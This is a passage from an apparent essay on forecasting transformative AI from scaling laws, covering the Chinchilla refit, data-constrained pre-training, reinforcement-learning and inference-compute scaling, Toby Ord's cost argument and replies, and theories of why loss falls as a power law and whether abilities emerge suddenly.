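| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Loss from finite model, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
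| Loss from finite data, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss, with E = 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The reducible part of the loss halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total falls by only about 6 percent. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14 to 16 percent. Whether that is a large gain depends on what the remaining errors are about, which the formula doesn't describe. Kaplan's law, which has no E term, predicts a 21 percent fall for the same hundredfold increase.

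The formula also gives the best split of compute between model size and data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this optimum, a little more compute lowers the loss by the same amount whether it goes into a larger model or more data. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is the square root of C when α and β are equal.

With the published constants, though, Chinchilla fails this test. The left side comes to 0.028 and the right side to 0.046, so by its own formula Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from the colors of the dots in one of the original graphs and refitted the formula. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter rather than 20, and fitted the points badly. Rounding β from 0.2849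 to 0.28 caused much of the error. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. This made the published error bars so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the two sides of the optimum condition are almost equal for Chinchilla, at about 0.028 each, and all three methods agree on the split. The predicted losses become 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the run with 100 times the compute. The old constants predicted 1.81 for the second run, which is slightly below the new value of E, so under the new fit no amount of compute would reach that loss. The difference between 1.81 and the new E is within the uncertainty in E, which is about 0.03. This uncertainty makes it harder to forecast when models will reach a particular loss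 close to E.

### When text is scarce

Both studies assumed a nearly unlimited supply of fresh text, although DeepMind went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training Chinchilla. When text runs short, developers can reuse it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) ran a large set of controlled experiments and found that training for several epochs (passes over the same data) helps, with diminishing returns. They also found that adding code to the training data let them scale about twice as far.

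They adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with an effective amount of data, D′. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the same approach to compare how well two kinds of language model learn from repeated text, explains how it works. In symbols:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant that controls how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ never exceeds (1 + R\*) times U, however often the developer repeats the text. If R\* were 10, a trillion repeated tokens could never be worth more than 11 trillion fresh ones.

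Under this formula, extra epochs never increase loss. In real training they can, because a model that sees the same text too often memorizes it and gets worse at predicting anything else (overfitting). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Muennighoff team knew this and removed most of the overfit runs before fitting the formula.

Kim's team at Stanford asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens. With standard methods, adding compute eventually made the results worse. The loss rose again after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team had tuned the number of epochs for each.

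They fixed this by greatly increasing weight decay, which makes memorizing harder by keeping the parameters small. The usual setting is 0.1, and their larger models needed 3.2. Loss then fell steadily with model size, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. They also tried ensembles, in which several models train separately and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. After some retuning, the predicted limit for an ensemble of such models was 3.27.

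Kim and colleagues estimate that enlarging both the models and the ensemble has the same effect as using 5.17 times as much data. A developer doesn't have to run the whole ensemble afterwards, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the improvement. In a separate test, the researchers trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Using an ensemble and repeated data, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the default method got from 73 billion.

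Compute can therefore substitute for data, up to a point. If the optimal amount of data grows as the square root of compute, a fivefold saving in data lets developers scale compute only about 27 times further (about one and a half OOMs) before they run short of data, ignoring the extra compute needed to achieve that saving. The limits of 3.43 and 3.27 are also extrapolated from a few small models trained on 200 million tokens, and Chinchilla's dataset was 7,000 times larger. Kim's team did test larger datasets, and their fitted curves predict that the gain will persist, but reaching Chinchilla's scale requires extrapolating those curves a long way.

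*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in earlier recipes, which could produce a higher loss on a bigger budget, partly because they kept settings such as weight decay fixed as models grew. The team fitted rules for changing these settings with scale, tested them at up to 12 times the compute of the runs used for fitting, and lowered the loss by more than 0.15 nats on a dataset of 100 million tokens. That is more than the gain from 100 times the compute in the Chinchilla example, though a model trained on so little text has much more room to improve.

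Some kinds of text run out before others. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the scaling laws to cases where a developer repeats a scarce kind of text within a larger mixture. It also cites evidence that good text in one language can partly make up for a shortage in another.

The other option is to have a model write more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a generator model rewrites each real document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the originals. The researchers train 300-million-parameter models on a mixture of real and rewritten text, for as long as it helps, and measure how the loss changes with the number of rewrites per document. This tests whether training on reworded versions of a document is better than repeating the original. But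 the generator has its own training data, so any improvement may partly come from knowledge it passes on, which wouldn't help a developer whose best model had already been trained on all the available text. This objection doesn't apply to a result from Kim and colleagues, who trained a new model to imitate an old one of the same size and design and found that the new one had a lower loss.

### When the recipe is wrong

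Smooth scaling depends on a training recipe that suits each model size, and a poor recipe isn't always obvious. Porian and colleagues found that a better warmup and better settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small scales but hardly at all at large ones. A poor recipe can therefore hurt small models more than large ones and make the benefits of scale look larger than they are. They also found that the loss followed a predictable curve with well-tuned settings, while the curves from their other setups extrapolated poorly.

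People who train large models describe many other ways that training can go wrong. Signals inside a network can grow or fade as it gets wider and deeper, until training stalls or breaks down. This is why Amodei's list of seven ingredients included two conditions for keeping the calculation stable. Older optimizers work poorly on large networks. A small bug may leak information about the token a model is supposed to predict. Only a large model learns to exploit the leak, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the expensive run. The data can also be so simple that the model soon learns everything in it, or so noisy that there is little to learn.

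Most of these fixes are gradual engineering improvements, which the compute-centric hypothesis allows for. But the published curves mostly show results from after the fixes were found, so forecasters can't use the curves to predict how long it will take to find the next fixes.

### Beyond the tested range

When done well, these experiments show that loss falls smoothly as compute and data increase over many orders of magnitude. I think this finding is about as well supported as any in the subject. Different teams have reproduced the main result with different data, and have predicted the results of larger runs before training them.

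These experiments provide much weaker evidence about scales that nobody has tried. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own curve, so fits to the small, medium and large runs gave different predictions, and they had only two runs at Chinchilla's scale. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on runs left out of the fitting, and in one comparison the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Predictions are also better when the fitted runs vary in their combination of model size and data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that laws fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters do poorly at other ratios. The Chinchilla formula explained on average 78 percent of the variation there, and Kaplan's explained 50 percent. This matters in practice because developers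 now often train small models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run.

Forecasting transformative AI may require extrapolating these fits very far. Gwern's requirement is over a million times Chinchilla's compute. At that scale, with 20 tokens per parameter, the original Chinchilla constants predict a loss of about 1.72 and the corrected ones about 1.83. The two fits came from the same experiments and differ by only 0.04 for Chinchilla itself. The gap of 0.11 at the larger scale is almost as large as the reduction in loss that the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase over Chinchilla's compute.

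A loss curve also doesn't show which tasks a model will do better as its loss falls. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests but did worse on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Porian and colleagues point out that most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models as small as theirs. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to economic growth, which can look smooth in total without showing which technologies are behind it.

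## Experiments with reinforcement learning and inference compute

When Gwern made his forecast in 2020, nearly all the compute used for a language model went into pre-training. Since 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute for RL and for longer reasoning at inference, so the compute-centric hypothesis now has to cover all three.

RL compute was at first small relative to pre-training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. The paper also notes that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3. Forecasters can't simply add up pre-training, RL and inference compute, because a FLOP used for one doesn't produce the same improvement as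 a FLOP used for another.

### One step of reinforcement learning

RL is simplest when a program can check the answer. In Khatri and colleagues' main setup, a model with 8 billion parameters receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 answers to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. A program gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct. The average score is −0.5, so each correct answer, with a score of 1, is 1.5 above the average, and each wrong one, with a score of −1, is 0.5 below it. After rescaling, these differences determine how strongly the update raises the probability of tokens in the correct answers and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems.

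If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 16 attempts have only a 1.6 percent chance of including a success, while 512 attempts have about a 40 percent chance.

RL also provides little information per unit of compute. In pre-training the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in these experiments it got a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long. Generating the answers took most of the compute, with 64 of the 80 chips producing text and 16 updating the model.

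### Ways of spending inference compute

The most common way to spend inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it can try several approaches and check its own steps. Another is to sample many answers to the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

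A model that is right 5 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, using 100 times as much compute as a single attempt. Someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and Pass@N is the score the model would get if that selection were perfect. Unit tests can do the selection for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer, but if one particular mistake is more common than the right answer, extra samples make the developer more likely to choose the mistake.

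### From o1 to a fitted curve

OpenAI announced o1 in 2024 with two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, and both showed nearly straight lines with compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), worked out that each covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL, and from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference. A graph from the o3 launch extended the RL curve to a factor of about 10,000, over which accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent.

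These graphs made the case that RL scales, but they came from a company announcing a product, and outsiders can't tell what else changed along the curve. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the first large public study, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held out from training and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

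R(C) is the score after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. The fitted ceiling was 64.5 percent. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another. So RL can be predictable, at least for one model learning one kind of problem with a stable recipe. Several recipes published by other developers became unstable or leveled off earlier.

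### Why the ceiling matters for extrapolation

Kaplan's pre-training law has no built-in limit, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. A score can't keep rising like that, because it can't exceed 100 percent. But the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, so the two are hard to tell apart there. The table below compares the S-curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the midpoint, using B = 1.7, the value from the 100,000-hour run.

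| RL compute | Share of possible gain, S-curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 3 × C_mid | 87% | 97% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 148% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99.96% | 246% |

The two predictions are close enough at three times the compute for noise to hide the difference. At ten times the compute, the straight line predicts an impossible result, while the S-curve implies that further RL on the same problems would barely help.

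A power law with a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, assumes that returns diminish from the start, so fitting it to the steep part of an S-curve puts the ceiling too high. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 100 percent. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, they got 74 percent. Fitting an S-curve gave 64.5 percent both times. The two formulas agree only at high compute, after the developer has paid for most of the run.

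In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so a forecaster at that point would have had no good way to choose between them. After step 200, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run bent toward a ceiling, as an S-curve does. Predictions held up well for mathematics tests and much less well for coding and planning tests.

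The ceiling also applies only to a particular model, set of problems and recipe. In the Khatri experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent under one recipe. Letting the model write longer answers raised it too. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. An RL run that levels off is therefore weak evidence that RL in general has leveled off, although each way of raising the ceiling has its own drawbacks.

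### Pre-training, problems and games

A better pre-trained model makes RL more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because an experimenter can control all the training data and verify every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then ran RL on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, pre-training loss predicted the score after a given amount of RL. When total compute was small, it was best to use most of it for pre-training, but the best share for RL grew with total compute, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. With longer pre-training, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text also reached a higher score and improved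 faster under RL.

This gives the compute-centric view a measured link between loss and task success, which it had lacked. The link comes from one narrow game and one small language model, so it may take a different form in a large model that does many kinds of work.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide RL compute between more problems, more attempts at each problem and more updates. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models (models before RL) with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then leveled off. In one set of runs, they tried up to 2,048 attempts, but 512 remained the best. They expect this saturation with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, much as a larger model stops helping when the training text runs out. If so, developers who want to keep scaling RL need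 a growing supply of suitable problems as well as chips.

RL outside language models can also scale predictably, depending on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores didn't extrapolate well, but Elo ratings did better. The team calculated these ratings by comparing pairs of agents on the same game levels and counting the higher score as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held up to 100 times the compute. However, the best model size in Craftax didn't grow steadily with compute, and the team doubts that scaling laws exist for every RL environment.

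### Does RL create abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, pre-training sets the limit on what RL can achieve.

The usual test is to give the base model and its RL-trained version many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues (2025), whose results Shen and colleagues summarize, found that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when the number of attempts is large. This can happen even when RL greatly improves the average success rate. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time will almost certainly solve both within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises its success rate on one problem to 90 percent and reduces the other to zero, its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1)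 rises from 1 to 45 percent, but the share of problems it solves within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

By contrast, Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a run of 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as having uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The test itself is also open to doubt, because a model given a thousand attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

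Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. On most of their mathematics tests, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. They also collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and compared the strategies used. RL reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, for example, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's answers used a binary search.

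A base model may have a strategy that does not appear in 16 samples. If it uses the strategy 5 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that all 16 samples will miss it. The same paper proves that RL can raise pass@N by making rare strategies more common, without adding new ones, so a higher pass@N does not prove that the model has gained a new ability.

The chess experiments suggest that RL's effect depends on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could make correct moves more likely even when they had been nearly absent before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. The *IsoCompute Playbook* likewise found that extra attempts during training mainly made models more consistent on easy problems and helped them solve more of the hard ones.

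The distinction matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because making a rare success reliable can have the same practical effect as creating an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right half the time can do every step, but it will finish the task only about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to be useful. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish in 82 percent of attempts.

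A more serious uncertainty is how far the gains spread. Cheng and Huang trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model with RL on the same mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Amodei expects RL on many environments to generalize, as training on broad text did, but these smaller experiments don't show that generalization is automatic.

### Ord's argument about cost

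Ord accepts that RL has produced large gains but thinks it uses compute very inefficiently. On the o1 graphs, the slope for RL was about half the slope for inference. Both graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. Raising AIME accuracy from 20 to 80 percent takes about 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

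Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Each step from one GPT model to the next, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, took about 100 times more pre-training compute. He cites two estimates that this is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute. He doubles the orders of magnitude to convert inference compute to RL compute, so one such step would take about a million times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still good value at first because developers started with so little of it. If RL adds 1 percent to the cost of pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training cost. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that raises it almost tenfold. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI was already spending about as much on RL as on pre-training. Ord calculated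 that another improvement the size of a GPT generation from RL alone would require replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs with five data centers of 200,000 GPUs each. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL.

Ord attributes most of the gain from the first reasoning models to longer reasoning, which RL had made useful. In one comparison, the reasoning was about 30 times longer. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but longer reasoning adds a cost each time the model is used. Ord concluded that the poor returns from RL push back the likely date of transformative AI.

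The million-fold figure is uncertain. It rests mostly on one company's results on one mathematics contest, and the later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 can't separate the effect of RL from that of other changes to the models. The figure is also extremely sensitive to the slope. If a better training method doubled the slope, RL would scale as well as inference, and a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 times the RL compute instead of a million times.

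### The replies

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, makes that objection in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It points out that the Khatri team's best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's slope has doubled. But OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a small part of total compute, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks.

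Epoch AI also replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but its price per token was higher, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. Costs fall because chips get cheaper, models learn to reason more concisely, and small models learn from the answers of large ones. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

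This answers Ord's point about how long the high costs last, but not his point about what the most advanced abilities cost when they first appear. Epoch AI agrees that RL opens up new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that longer outputs are expensive at first. It also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and may perform better on benchmarks than in actual use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found, in a large set of historical prices, that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress at the frontier had come from models that cost more to run.

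Higher spending per task can also mean that the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task, and argues that most recent progress probably hasn't come from an unsustainable rise in inference. A week of programming should take more tokens than a ten-minute fix, just as a programmer would charge more for it. For transformative AI, the relevant comparison is with what a person would charge for the same work. A model that needs 30 times the tokens to do work worth 100 times as much has become cheaper relative to human labor.

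Developers can also turn inference into training data. They can have a model use a lot of compute on hard problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce such answers directly. AlphaProof did a version of this with a hundred million generated proofs. Later users then benefit from the long reasoning without having to repeat it, and the improved model can start on harder problems. How much inference compute this saves depends on how well developers can check the answers. Mathematics and code have good checkers, but it may take years to show that a business plan is wrong, and training on unchecked answers would teach the next model the old one's mistakes.

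## Arguments about whether lower loss leads to general ability

Pre-training experiments show that more compute lowers the loss. To predict a date for transformative AI from this result, a forecaster also has to believe that a model with a low enough loss could do most intellectual work. This idea is older than the scaling laws. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 2011 paper whose authors asked whether a program could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the gap between people and simple statistical models in predicting text, which was 0.2 bits per character.

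### From prediction to understanding

Gwern's argument for the strong version of the hypothesis can be set out in four steps:

1. People who reason, calculate and scheme produce text, so a model that predicts varied text as well as possible must capture whatever produced it.
2. A model learns the easy regularities first.
3. After that, most of the avoidable error is in passages that a reader could predict only by understanding them.
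4. So if developers keep pushing the loss down, they will eventually get a model that understands and reasons in general.

Gwern uses addition to explain why a model would stop memorizing and start understanding. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of adding, so memorizing works well at first. But the web contains far more sums than that. The memorized list would have to keep growing, while the method stays the same size and eventually predicts better.

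Patel (2023) wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a skeptic. The believer points out that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language. Researchers also trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal activations.

These examples show that prediction can produce understanding. Scaling laws don't prove that it will keep doing so, because the average loss doesn't show which tokens improved. A model can also lower its average loss by learning more surnames, product codes and minor facts. Gwern gave this as one of his reasons for doubt. He estimated that errors such as bringing a dead character back to life add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the average, so training does little to correct them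 while the model still has facts to learn.

The same problem affects comparisons between models and people. Gwern's claim about replacing people in writing jobs was about a model that matched them on every string, not just on average. The skeptic in Patel's debate says models had already overtaken people at next-token prediction by 2023, when they could not do most people's jobs. Both can be right, because a model can be worse than people at following an argument and still have a lower average loss if it is far better at recalling names and quotations. This weakens Gwern's forecast, which took human-level average loss as its target.

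The skeptic also argues that compressing knowledge is different from having it. On this view, Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and having the theory didn't make him more intelligent. Similarly, when a model holds a compact version of physics, the training procedure did the compressing. GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from a few examples partly answers this argument. Gwern suggests that web text contains so many slightly different tasks that the most effective way to predict it is to learn how to pick up a new task. Training can therefore produce a model that can learn new tasks, although the patterns GPT-3 picked up were much simpler than relativity.

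### Two explanations of the power law

If researchers knew why loss follows a power law, they would have a better idea of what a model gains as it moves along the curve. One explanation is that a larger model approximates the structure of the data more finely. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that d numbers are enough to describe the relevant differences between inputs. The model divides this d-dimensional space into small cells and fits a straight-line approximation in each. With N parameters, the width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error in a cell is proportional to the width squared, and the loss to the error squared, so

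L ∝ N^(−4/d)

This worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks with a known number of inputs. For language, the exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but they measured at least 90. Their theory allows the measured d to be higher than the implied one when the data have extra structure, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it. Bahri and colleagues extended the approach to the amount of data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

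On this view, a model gets gradually better at everything as its cells shrink. A rare skill does not appear at any particular point, and the theory gives no reason to expect valuable skills to come early or late.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or the method for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used pieces first. If the k-th piece helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model with the first n pieces has a reducible loss (the part above the irreducible minimum) proportional to n^(−α). The overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small drops, one for each piece learned.

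Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers attribute this second pattern to tokens that depend on several quanta. They admit that it might be simpler to assume learning is gradual, and call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption".

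Their model implies that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, whereas Kaplan's exponents and the corrected Chinchilla exponents both imply that it falls slightly faster with data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their model with one in which skills are learned one after another at a steady rate. The second model gives equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which seems closer to published results.

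The quantization model implies that models learn rare skills late, even valuable ones, because the order of learning depends on how often text uses a skill. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times the data and about eight times the parameters, or roughly 84 times the compute. Learning a skill that matters for one token in a million hardly changes the average loss. However, developers could help models learn such a skill sooner by adding training text that uses it, and forecasters could use its frequency to estimate when models will learn it.

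### What newer theory changes

A smooth scaling curve is not, by itself, evidence that a model is learning to reason. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with random links. The loss followed a power law even though the data contained none. Predicting such a walk only requires learning a table of probabilities, which involves no reasoning.

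*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) questions the assumption that small models leave out rare features. In its toy model, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The loss then falls in inverse proportion to the network's width over a wide range of feature frequencies, and four families of public language models fit this pattern. If this is right, even a small model represents many rare features imprecisely, and the representations become more precise as the model grows. But the toy model has no transformer layers, so it covers how a model stores concepts but not how it reasons with them.

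The exponent describing how fast loss falls with more data may depend on the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. The predicted exponents were 0.185 for a set of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, broadly in line with the paper's experiments. In this theory, more data helps mainly by letting a model use words further back. For the stories, looking ten times further back takes about 58 times as much data. This fits Gwern's view that later gains come from distant parts of a text, but the models in the experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context.

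Liu and Gore (2026) argue in the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* that the scaling exponents of current language models come from general features of how transformers learn, and that data and design change only the constants. They suggest that exponents that depend on the text describe an earlier phase of training. If they are right, improvements to current methods act as a multiplier on compute, as the definition of effective compute assumes. They say the hypothesis needs more verification.

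### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as typical cases, in which models perform at chance up to some size and much better beyond it.

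Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps in ability might be a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing grading, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently, its chance of passing is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
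| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Success on a multi-step task stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly, even if accuracy per step improves steadily. Researchers who measure accuracy per step can predict this rise, but the prediction is less reliable for models that notice and correct their own mistakes.

Later work found jumps in performance that remain under a different metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the probability the model gave the right answer. Performance still stayed flat until pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. They proposed defining emergence by loss rather than model size. Their results support the view that loss has some connection with ability, but not that every ability will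 appear at some attainable loss.

Some sudden changes may be due to luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition from different random starting points and tests them on longer sums. The results form two clusters, even on a continuous score. A graph with one model per size could therefore jump because one model landed in the better cluster. Other thresholds depend on the model's architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve, however the task is scored.

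Such thresholds may be uncommon in ordinary benchmarks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of two sets of public models (1,186 and 4,569 models) that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with Du's result, because MMLU was one of the twelve. But pooling many kinds of models can hide a jump that occurs at a different point in each family, and Du's team compared models by loss.

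Schaeffer's explanation seems right for many of the original examples, but forecasters still need to know which steps a job consists of and how accurate a model must be at each. For most jobs, nobody has measured this.

### The Scaling Paradox

Even if lower loss brings general ability, reaching a low enough loss may take too much compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". In Kaplan's law, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, but Ord argues that they haven't changed how steeply that compute rises as loss falls.

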